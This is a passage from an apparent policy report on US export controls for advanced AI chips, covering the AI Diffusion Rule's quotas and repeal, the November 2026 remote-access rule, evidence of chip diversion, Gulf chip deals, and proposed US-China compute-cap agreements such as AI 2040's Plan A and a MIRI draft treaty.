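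The company would have done better to become an approved national operator. Its allowance would have reached 60,000 H100s in the spring of 2025, 80,000 in the summer and 100,000 in the last quarter, leaving the national cap free for other buyers. But this route, too, probably depended on the Malaysian government. BIS wrote in one passage only that it might seek assurances from the host government, but the detailed guidelines required an arrangement between the two governments before approval.

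An American cloud company could have built the data centre instead, but to stay within the 7 per cent limit it would have needed at least 1.4 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Google, which had about 5 million at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, could have placed 350,000 in Malaysia, while a company with 300,000 could have placed only 21,000. Malaysia would have hosted the chips, but the American company would have owned them and chosen the customers.

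The exemption for small orders was of little use for a project of this size, because importing 100,000 H100s within a year would have taken 59 separate buyers. BIS treated the ultimate parent company as the buyer, so a firm could not increase its allowance by setting up subsidiaries, though it might have tried using shell companies whose common owner was hard to trace.

The choice of chip would also have mattered. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s has a total of 3.6 billion TPP. Even the doubled national cap would have covered only about 44,000 of these chips, and an approved national operator could not have installed all 100,000 until the last quarter of 2026.

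So a middle-group country could have had a large data centre, but unless a foreign cloud company built it, the country's government would almost certainly have needed an agreement with the US government first.

### The objections and the defence

India and Israel complained about being left out of the favoured group, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The paper, from a Washington think tank, defended the rule's basic structure but proposed substantial changes. It recommended admitting Israel, Switzerland and the entire EU to the favoured group, and argued that the risk of smuggling there was low and that excluding partners would do serious diplomatic damage. Part of India's difficulty was its size. The paper expected India to reach the national cap quickly and recommended a higher one.

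The European Commission immediately objected that the rule restricted sales to some member states and not others. It argued that European purchases were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security threat. The split would also have been awkward in practice, because goods normally move freely within the EU's single market. A company moving a large shipment of AI servers from Germany to Poland could have needed an American licence.

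Poorer countries had a different reason for concern. A government agreement could double a country's cap, but the rule described no way to move from the middle group to the favoured one. The Carnegie Endowment warned that this could look like a plan to exclude the Global South permanently, and proposed that Washington say openly that countries could move up.

Nvidia called the rule misguided and argued that it would weaken America's lead by driving customers to other suppliers. In the short run that seems doubtful. Huawei makes far less AI compute than Nvidia, so a buyer that Nvidia had to turn away would have had few other suppliers. Chips were also so scarce by May 2026 that Nvidia could probably have sold the same chips elsewhere. The argument is stronger in the long run, because a country that expects Washington to refuse it chips has a reason to support other suppliers, even if their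 chips are worse for now.

The rule's defenders mainly replied that most buyers would hardly have noticed the caps. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that most data centres contain far fewer than 50,000 H100s, and larger projects could go through approved operators. The rule also placed no new limits on using AI models over the internet, so a hospital in Nairobi could have used an American model without owning any chips.

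Carnegie's writers also defended the worldwide rule as a response to smuggling. After Washington tightened controls on the Gulf and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in South-East Asia, and they expected it to move again if the government kept adding countries one by one. A worldwide rule would at least have covered the next country before smuggling moved there. But they thought the rule's exemption for small orders was too generous, because smugglers could order through shell companies. They suggested lowering it from 1,700 H100s a year to about 300 and then doubling it annually. They also saw no security benefit in the 7 per cent limit, given the conditions that approved operators already had to meet.

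The defence is fairly convincing on the number of chips, at least for 2025. It is less convincing for 2027, when 50,000 H100s would have been a much smaller share of the world's compute. It also doesn't address the complaint about rank, since a Polish minister with no plans for a 50,000-chip data centre could still resent that Germany could build one without permission.

### Eighteen months between announcement and repeal

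On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It promised a replacement. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's account of the repeal, says the decision came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

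But the press release could not repeal the regulation. In November 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the department should have submitted its announcement to Congress. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued the following May, the GAO found that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress. The repeal did not yet need submitting because it was still only a plan.

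The finding confirmed how unclear the law had become, but it did not bring the quotas back. Pillsbury said companies had to weigh the risks of compliance for themselves. In June 2026 the department issued guidance that narrowed its promise. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the department had never meant to spare buyers headquartered in embargoed countries, because the licence requirement for them predated the AI Diffusion Rule.

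The repeal moved slowly. The department sent a follow-up rule to the White House for review in February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), but the repeal did not formally take effect until 19 November. BIS (2026) presented the new rule as a measure on remote access to chips. The rule also replaces quotas for most of the world with licence requirements for sales to named countries.

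### A quota that one government can withdraw

BIS had fixed its quotas three years ahead to make them predictable, but they lasted only four months. Most middle-group countries probably welcomed the repeal, since they could now buy more, but they had no more control over it than over the quotas. In under two years, Malaysia went from a cap of 50,000 H100s to no enforced cap and then, in November 2026, to a licence requirement for most buyers. A data centre takes longer than that to pay for itself, so even a large quota gives its planners little security if the supplying country can change it alone.

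The end of the AI Diffusion Rule leaves open whether quotas by country can last. The rule had opponents at home and abroad, but the president also changed between its publication and its starting date, and there is no way to tell whether it would have survived otherwise. It also ended too soon to settle whether shell companies would exploit the exemption for small orders, how many governments would sign agreements to double their caps, or whether refused buyers would turn to Huawei. When BIS published the rule, the list of countries that had given the necessary assurances was still empty.

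The drafting of the quotas is better evidence than their outcome. BIS expressed limits for about 150 countries in one unit, with an account for each country and rules for broken chips. On paper, the unit caused few problems. Sorting countries into groups caused far more. A future scheme without groups would avoid disputes over rank, but it would have to treat Switzerland and a known smuggling hub alike or find another way to distinguish between them.

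The United States set no limit on its own compute or on world production, so chips that Malaysia could not buy would have gone to someone else. If several powers agreed to cap the total, a larger quota for Malaysia would mean fewer chips for another country, possibly the United States itself, and the bargaining would be harder.

Morrison Foerster lists two main provisions that survived the repeal: an exception for companies that make or store chips, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced AI chips. Neither is a quota, but a later administration that wanted to ration chips by country again would already have jurisdiction over chips made in Taiwan, wherever they were going.

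## Who decides now which countries get advanced chips?

The US government still largely decides which countries get advanced chips, although the quotas of the AI Diffusion Rule are gone. It uses general licensing rules and deals with individual governments. Nvidia and the other suppliers then choose among the buyers it allows, because they cannot fill every order.

### The rule of November 2026

The general rules changed on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It is an "interim final rule", so it applies at once, though the public can comment until 19 January 2027. It ended the worldwide licence requirement, brought back the older requirements for countries that the United States distrusts, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to those countries.

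| Where the chips are going | Is a licence needed because of the destination? |
|---|---|
| Most countries, such as India, Poland and Kenya | No |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States |
| Countries already under controls before 2025, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| China and the other countries under a US arms embargo | Yes |

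A Kenyan company can therefore import as many chips as it can pay for, as long as it has no Chinese parent and doesn't rent large amounts of compute to Chinese customers. But this may not last, because the Secretary of Commerce can add a country to the five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, says this gives the Secretary wide discretion over buyers. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

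Being on the list affects a country's chip designers as well as its buyers. A manufacturer such as TSMC has to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless there is evidence to the contrary. The new rule gives designers in countries that face a licence requirement fewer ways to provide that evidence. A Brazilian start-up, for example, would now find it harder to get TSMC to make a chip it had designed.

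### Renting to Chinese customers

The other half of the rule applies to data centres everywhere. Chinese companies already needed a licence to buy advanced AI chips in any country, but not to rent them. BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Malaysian company could legally buy chips that its Chinese customer could not, and rent them to that customer.

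Now a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

or about 330 of the newer B200s. Nvidia also sells whole racks with 72 chips each. At the B200's rating, a rack comes to about 2.6 million TPP, so a data centre could rent out four racks to Chinese customers and would cross the threshold with the fifth. It would get there sooner with newer chips.

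This is a small amount of compute for a frontier developer. If 760 H100s ran for three months at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fortieth of the 10²⁶ that the AI Diffusion Rule used to define a controlled frontier model. It is enough for a university group or a medium-sized company, and the rule does not restrict such customers. It also exempts the kind of recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

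Morrison Foerster point out that the threshold applies to linked data centres taken together, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting one cluster among several connected buildings. They add that it also applies to later changes of use. If a data centre in Thailand bought its chips for Thai customers and then rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, it would need a licence at that point. Data centres already over the threshold have 90 days from the start of the rule, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

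### Two data centres in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company and an American cloud company are building identical data centres in Malaysia, each planned for 10,000 H100s.

The Malaysian company's supplier has to apply for a licence before it can ship anything, and again when the company wants to expand. The American company's supplier can ship straight away. It only has to file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). While chips are scarce, a supplier may well prefer an order that needs no licence application and carries no risk of refusal, so the Malaysian company could lose its place in the queue even if BIS would eventually have approved the licence.

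Once the chips are running, the same rules apply to both owners. Each needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s, or 15.8 million TPP, to a Chinese company, but not to rent it 500 or to serve a Malaysian hospital. The extra licence therefore depends on who owns the chips, not on who uses them. A Japanese or German owner would be treated like the Malaysian one, which is less favourable treatment for companies from countries that the AI Diffusion Rule had favoured.

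One argument for the distinction is that American companies are easier for the US government to inspect and punish, and the largest have far more to lose than a small new operator. But American ownership is also likely to persist, because if the American company later wanted to sell its chips to the Malaysian one, the sale would need a licence too, even though the chips would stay in the country. A Malaysian investor who wants to avoid these licensing requirements would do best to provide the land, building and electricity, and let an American company own the chips.

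### The evidence of diversion

BIS chose the five countries because it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. Diversion can mean smuggling, in which the chips go on to China, or renting, in which the chips stay where they are and a Chinese customer uses them over a network. Until November, smuggling was illegal and renting mostly was not, though people often conflate the two in public discussion.

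The best-known case involves both renting and suspected smuggling. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, put them in data centres across South-East Asia and rented them to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, puts the reported deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed at $12 billion. American officials also suspect that some of the chips ended up in China, but this has not been proven. The renting was open enough that Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, calls it largely the product of a system the US government had chosen.

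*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, found that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records to China. Much of this gap comes from differences in how customs offices record trade rather than from wrongdoing. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a server made in Taiwan and sent through Malaysia appears in China's figures for this trade but not in Taiwan's. Many of these servers are also ordinary, unrestricted models.

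The prices are stronger evidence. Servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary machines. The eight H100s in a typical AI server would have cost about $270,000 at release. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would be about 220,000 chips. From their own data, which they sell to investors and don't publish in full, they estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That would be roughly a million chips, which is compatible with Epoch AI's range for smuggling up to the end of 2025.

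So there is good evidence that many chips have been diverted, some of them through Malaysia and Indonesia. The evidence for choosing these exact five countries is weaker. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), from the little-known news site Bureaucracy Times, notes that the rule does not explain, country by country, why these five are on the list. The trade figures above cover South-East Asia, not Brazil. Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source of re-exported chips is the United States itself.

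### Can the rule be enforced?

A licence requirement only stops the sales that someone recognises as needing a licence. The supplier has to find out who will use the chips and who ultimately owns that customer, and a Chinese company can hide by renting through a shell company. It could also rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, which would keep each operator under the threshold. These 7,500 chips would be of little use for training one large model, since training needs fast connections between chips, but they could run a finished model for a great many users. The threshold therefore probably limits training better than it limits use.

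Renting within the United States is another gap. According to Nanos and colleagues, a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad. They expect Congress to pass further restrictions.

In a very unusual announcement, BIS, the agency in charge, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A former State Department official quoted by TechSpot concluded that the Commerce Department, to which BIS belongs, had resisted the rule to the end. If so, the officials who must process the licences and pursue violations work for a department that did not want the rule. They also have no published target to meet, so it will be hard to tell in a year whether the rule has worked.

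In the short run, the greater problem may be that suppliers do more than the rule requires. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean press report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to all four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro, which build servers with Nvidia's chips, have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver existing orders, and banks have put loans for related projects on hold. A Thai company with no Chinese customers would then get no chips, even though the rule would allow BIS to license them. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* that Singapore's government is discussing the details with Washington and says it does not condone companies using the country to get round other states' laws.

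### Chips by agreement in the Gulf

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have needed licences since 2023, and both have responded by negotiating directly with the White House. The outlines of their deals date from President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. The plan for the UAE was up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Press reports at the time said a fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country.

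In return, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE, and to align its security rules with those of the United States. Two months earlier it had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy over ten years. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion and raised this to almost $1 trillion in November 2025. These sums cover many industries and probably include investments that would have happened anyway, so dividing them by the number of chips would not give the price of a chip.

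Chips have arrived more slowly than promised. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. The GB300 is a more powerful successor to the B200. G42's allowance was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year it had expected.

An authorisation is also only permission to ship. The same month, Microsoft said it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under earlier licences and now had permission for the equivalent of another 60,400. Measured by TPP, these are equivalent to about 7,000 and 19,000 H100s. Deliveries have presumably grown since then, but the announcement of 500,000 chips a year, made a year and a half ago, does not show how many chips have been licensed or are running in data centres.

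Even so, the two countries have done better than most. The UAE could now import ten times as many chips every year as the AI Diffusion Rule's basic national cap would have allowed it in three. But its supply is less certain, because it has no published schedule like the one for approved operators. Officials in Washington can slow the licences whenever the promised investment is late or relations worsen.

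The Commerce Department seems to have considered applying this more generally. A draft from earlier in 2026 would have required advance authorisation for any purchase of more than 1,000 GB300s, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The November rule has no such requirement for most of the world.

### American packages and Pax Silica

Countries that can't offer a trillion dollars have two other American schemes to consider. Neither is a quota.

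The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump set up by executive order in July 2025, invites groups of American companies to put together complete packages of AI technology for foreign buyers. A package includes chips, servers, networking, cloud services, AI models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The companies name the countries they want to sell to, and if the Commerce Department selects a package, government lenders can support it with loans, guarantees or other finance.

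This could help a country like Kenya, which is limited more by money than by licences. In return, the country would take the whole package from American suppliers and depend on them for models and cloud software as well as chips. The programme is meant to create this dependence, to keep other countries from building on Chinese technology. A selected package still needs any export licence that the rules require.

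The second scheme, Pax Silica, is a group of countries that the State Department brought together in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the UAE and India followed early in 2026. Members agree to protect sensitive technology, coordinate investment and reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers, which mainly means China. The declaration isn't binding and includes no commitment to supply chips.

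Singapore's experience suggests that members shouldn't rely on Washington to treat them better when it hands out licences. Singapore was one of the original signatories, and less than a year later it was on the list of five. Malaysia tried to show good faith in a different way, by requiring its own permits for exports of American AI chips from July 2025, and it is on the list too. Cooperation did not keep either country off the list, though the terms might have been worse without it.

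### How suppliers divide what they have

A country that needs no licence, or has one, still has to find a seller. No law sets how Nvidia divides its chips among, say, Brazil, India and Poland. Large cloud companies order early and in enormous quantities, so buyers from smaller countries usually get access to the chips through them or wait.

Nvidia has also started to impose its own rules. A week before the government acted, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the company was setting its cloud partners abroad a quota of 51 per cent non-Chinese business. Unlike most quotas in this field, which limit what customers outside China can have, this one reserves capacity for them. A single rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sells for $2.8 million on the black market, which gives some idea of the unmet demand.

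Sales to China itself compete for the same supply. In January 2026 BIS stopped refusing nearly all applications for chips of the class of Nvidia's H200 and began to consider them case by case. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and better memory, and so has the same TPP. The conditions, which the Federal Register sets out, include a volume limit:

shipments of a chip to China ≤ 50% of shipments of the same chip to customers in the United States

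If American customers had received 400,000 chips of one type, China could get 200,000. The seller must also certify that its exports won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from them, and the Chinese buyer must keep out unauthorised remote users. The chips have to pass through the United States for testing, which subjects them to a 25 per cent tariff that the government introduced at the same time on chips of this class, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) raised doubts about how enforceable such conditions are.

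The conditions protect only American customers, so H200 sales to China could delay chips for other countries. The think tank IFP estimates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, because both need the same kind of memory. The delayed B200s would provide 1.7 times as much compute as China gained. This estimate is an upper limit because it assumes that memory makers can't increase their output at all. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January. On the same assumption, filling those orders would delay 1.5 million B200s. If the certificates prevented any delay for American customers, the whole delay would fall on buyers in the rest of the world. The orders may not become deliveries, though, and early in the year Beijing was discouraging companies from buying the chips.

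Talks between Presidents Trump and Xi could change the terms again, and a buyer in Malaysia would have no part in those talks. The November rule came out shortly before the two presidents were due to meet, and it was still in force on 4 December. Nanos and colleagues expected American policy to become stricter, but a future bargain could still loosen it.

Chinese chips are the obvious alternative for countries that can't get American ones, but few are available so far. Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, and Chinese customers want most of it. Buyers also run a legal risk. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could violate American export controls, with penalties up to imprisonment.

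A Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would run 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026 as part of a national AI system. The matter was so sensitive that her office withdrew the statement the next day, even though the system would have been very small. If Huawei's output grows enough for it to export in quantity, a US refusal to allow chip exports will matter less, but a country that switches to Huawei would then need Beijing's consent for its next order.

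## What would a deal between the United States and China leave for other countries?

The United States and China have no agreement to cap AI chips or robots, but two groups have published detailed proposals for one. These proposals are the best available guide to what other countries could expect. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a scenario describing how a team of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the years to 2040 should go. The team calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, published a draft agreement in November 2025.

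Both groups fear that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, before anyone knows how to control it. They want the United States and China to slow or stop this work together, mainly by controlling chips. In both proposals, the two countries agree on the terms first and other countries join afterwards.

### How Plan A would work

In the scenario, an American president offers China a deal around 2029. China accepts because it shares some of the fears and because it is behind, so it would benefit from an agreement that keeps the two countries level. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the scenario, explains how the deal would work.

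The two governments first order the few companies that design or make AI chips to deliver new chips only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides check that they do.

The two governments then draw up a register of the chips already in the world. Most of these are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records should lead to most of the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could trace 98.5 per cent of the chips.

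Once the United States and China know where the chips are, each moves its chips into licensed data centres that the other can inspect. Monitoring equipment there shows what the chips are doing. Companies have to publish the research they do in data centres that train models, but they can keep their customers' business private. Each country still regulates its own companies, so the plan needs no world regulator.

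Training then resumes under a ceiling on model capabilities, and both countries raise the ceiling at the same rate. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI is as good as the best human experts. If researchers can work out how to make more powerful AI trustworthy, superintelligence follows in 2040. Otherwise, the pause continues.

The proposal favours this over a complete halt on the grounds that no deal is likely to last. Astral Codex Ten points to the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, which held for a few decades and ran out in 2026. A complete halt would also give a hidden project using the missing 1.5 per cent of chips more time to succeed.

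### Permits for chips and robots

Controlling AI research would not slow the economy much. By 2033 the American economy in the scenario is growing by more than 80 per cent a year, as AI takes over mental work and robots take over physical work. Governments worry about the upheaval and about one country outgrowing the others, so the member countries agree to "cap their total robot and compute production at 'only' 4x annual growth", as quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario. Companies need permits, which they can trade, and AI-run industry has to stay inside special economic zones that all parties can monitor.

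In an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes a tighter limit, with permits holding growth to about one doubling a year. Over three years, a stock that doubles annually grows to 8 times its size, while one that quadruples annually grows to 64 times. The two limits might both hold if hardware quadruples while the whole economy, which also needs land and materials, only doubles. But at one point in the interview Kokotajlo describes compute and robots themselves as doubling once a year.

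The caps are enormous by today's standards. The scenario caps the United States at 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents for 2032. The whole world had about 5 million industrial robots in 2025 and 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Permits are scarce in the scenario only because a robot that can do a person's job is worth so much that companies want far more robots than the caps allow.

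A robot permit costs around $200,000, almost seven times the average price of a humanoid today, so most of what a buyer pays for a robot goes to the permit's issuer. If the American cap had been 20 million the year before, the government would raise $12 trillion by auctioning the 60 million new permits, or about $35,000 for every American. In the scenario, this money pays for a citizen's dividend, which accounts put at $25,000 to $45,000 a year at the start.

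For a small country, the size of its quota could matter more than the price of robots. At $200,000 per permit, a state with permits for 100,000 robots would hold an asset worth $20 billion. It could use the permits, or sell them if the rules allowed sales across borders. If a state had no permits, its companies would have to pay a foreign treasury $200,000 for each robot, on top of the robot's price.

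A footnote in the scenario describes severe limits on robot production "negotiated by the governments of the world", which suggests that countries would bargain over their shares of robots rather than follow a formula. According to the review, this would probably be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, even between the United States and China. Equal shares per person would reduce China's lead in robots over the United States, while Washington would object to shares based on the robots each country already has. Countries would also disagree about what counts as a robot. The review suggests leaving robots out of the main deal and adding them a year or two later, because the military worry that robots could quickly rebuild chip factories if the deal failed is small at first.

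### What other countries would get

Other countries join Plan A as what Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They agree to follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI models and a share of the income from AI. The blog adds that none of this is strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI on its own, but it is a nice gesture.

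Access to models is the most reliable of these benefits, because the plan depends on it. Kokotajlo wants several companies in several countries to reach the frontier so that no one has a monopoly. If every leading company has to publish its training methods, a company in France or India can copy them, but it still needs chips to do so. The plan would also ban the open release of the most advanced models, so a country with little compute would have to rent access to one instead of downloading it.

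Renting would raise a confidentiality problem. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on the scenario, nearly all AI use would run on hardware that inspecting governments can physically tap. Of about 100 billion H100-equivalents worldwide, the plan reserves only 100,000 for services that keep no record of what users ask. Kenya's health ministry, for example, might reasonably wonder who could read its questions. In reply, one of the scenario's writers said the plan would still work with far more private use and without the ban on open models. A commenter expected European governments to audit a European company's service together so that they could trust it with state secrets. This is plausible for Europe but would be harder for Kenya.

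The share of income that other countries would get is much vaguer. Astral Codex Ten has the American dividend reaching $1.6 million per person in 2035 but gives no figure for people elsewhere. In the scenario's footnote, the wealth of the average human rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, but that average would rise just as much if nearly all the gains went to Americans and Chinese.

### What happens to an economy that grows at 3 per cent?

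Astral Codex Ten uses a sum to explain why the two powers would want to limit growth. Suppose their economies start out equal, and America's then grows by 150 per cent a year while China's grows by 100 per cent. After ten years the ratio between them is

(2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3

so the American economy is about nine times as large and, in the blog's words, "could easily crush its rival". A common cap on growth prevents this.

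The same sum looks much worse for a country outside the boom. If its economy grows by 3 per cent a year, a healthy rate today, while another doubles every year, then after ten years it has fallen behind by a factor of

(2 ÷ 1.03)¹⁰ ≈ 760

This country would end up about a third richer than it was, and it could probably import many things very cheaply. But relative to China's, its economy would fall from a tenth of the size to less than a seven-thousandth, so its government could hardly outbid anyone for chips or afford a comparable army.

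If a country waits five years for its first large allotment of chips and robots, its size relative to the leaders falls about 28-fold. If every country is under the same growth cap, the latecomer can then match the leaders' growth rate but can't close the gap. To catch up, it would need permission to grow faster than they do.

These factors depend on the scenario's growth rates, which many economists would find absurd. *Plan A by AI 2040* forecasts growth of 30 to 60 per cent a year. At 40 per cent, a country growing by 3 per cent a year would still fall behind about 22-fold in ten years, far more than any country has in a decade of peace.

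### Rival data centres in Canada and Mongolia

Plan A also gives a few countries the odd role of hosting the two powers' data centres. In the scenario, China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia.

The reason is the risk that the deal breaks down. While it holds, both countries keep adding chips, so if they started racing again they could have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. Tom Davidson, a researcher who commented on the plan, argues that this could make the race faster and more dangerous than if there had never been a deal. The plan is therefore meant to ensure that the new chips are destroyed if the deal ends. Neither government would trust the other to destroy its own, so each puts them where its rival could seize them. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move on the Chinese data centres in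 Canada, and China would destroy the chips remotely to keep them out of American hands. The roles would be reversed in Mongolia, which borders only China and Russia. The plan's term for this is "mutually assured compute destruction". The hope is that it would deter cheating and be less likely to start a world war, because neither country would have to bomb the other's homeland. Alternatively, each side could control kill switches in the other's data centres.

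Hosts would receive payments, jobs and a share of the new AI economy. They would probably get new power stations too, because the plan would need far more electricity than Mongolia could spare. Even if future chips did the same work as an H100 with a tenth of the power, 100 million H100-equivalents would draw 10 gigawatts, not far below the 13.8 gigawatts of all identifiable AI data centres in 2024. Mongolia's contract would determine whether it could use any of the chips itself.

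Host countries face a serious risk because the scenario picks the places least secure against the rival's military intervention. If things went wrong, Mongolia would have to expect Chinese troops on its soil, and Canada would take part in seizing Chinese property. The critical essay's author notes, in a reply to one of the scenario's authors, that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would argue about whether a dangerous AI project had begun, so leaders might well act for reasons unrelated to AI. Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that valuable and deliberately vulnerable sites could tempt someone to strike first.

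The paper puts the chance of the deal failing or badly weakening by 2040 at about one half, so a sensible host would ask for most of its payment in advance and want power stations that would be useful without the data centres. Canada and Mongolia could probably negotiate favourable terms, because few places meet the condition. Kenya and Brazil would not qualify for this role because neither power could quickly seize a site there, but they could still host ordinary data centres.

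### The MIRI draft and a small university

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from MIRI, proposes halting the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. Any training run above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is strict, since training some well-known open models from 2025 took four or five times as much compute. People could keep using existing models.

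The draft bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fill two ordinary servers, but a single server with eight of the newer B200s would exceed the limit. The limit is about a hundredth of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer order each year without a licence.

Many university clusters are larger than this. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would need to reach the two training limits if they ran at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed.

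| H100s in the cluster | Monitored facility needed? | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No | 18 days | 5 years |
| 64 | Yes | 5 days | 15 months |
| 1,000 | Yes | 7 hours | 29 days |

A university in Uruguay that used 64 H100s for weather models and medical images could not plausibly build anything near the frontier, since even an illegal training run would take over a year. But it would have to either accept inspectors, move its chips to a monitored national centre or get rid of three quarters of them. Even with 16 chips, it would need approval for any training run longer than 18 days. The draft also restricts research that makes general AI more capable, which would limit what the university's computer scientists could study. Scher and colleagues want exceptions for safe, specialised uses, so the weather models would probably be allowed.

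Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because, they say, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year as methods improve. Without restrictions on research, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years to give the same protection, and inspectors would eventually have to watch home computers. They accept the burden on research partly to avoid this.

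The draft is easier on poorer countries than Plan A in one respect. If frontier AI stops improving, the leaders' advantage grows more slowly and existing models have time to spread. Kokotajlo thinks that even after a complete freeze, AI would bring a change as large as the internet over 20 years. But the draft gives other countries no share of AI income. Members could expect security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that stay out would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and perhaps economic sanctions. If they tried to build superintelligence, they would also face efforts to disrupt the project.

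The draft also treats other countries as a more serious threat. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up, probably within a couple of years. An agreement without the others would then fail. Astral Codex Ten, by contrast, treats their membership as a courtesy. If Scher and colleagues are right, a country with a few good AI companies has some bargaining power, but also risks becoming a target of enforcement.

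### How would inspectors check other countries?

In a country such as Malaysia, the process would start with a register of the chips that Nvidia and its partners had sold to local buyers, and owners would have to declare the chips they had. Scher and colleagues propose comparing these declarations with intelligence reports, electricity use and information from whistleblowers, and letting inspectors visit suspicious sites at short notice. Inspectors would also check whether chips in declared data centres were training new models or only running existing ones.

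Tracing 98.5 per cent of the world's chips would be difficult. Out of 15 million H100-equivalents, the registrars could miss only 225,000. China alone has about 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's median estimate, or more than 4 per cent of the total, so the registrars would have to find most of the smuggled chips as well as all the legal ones. Reaching 98.5 per cent will be easier by 2029 if legal sales grow faster than smuggling.

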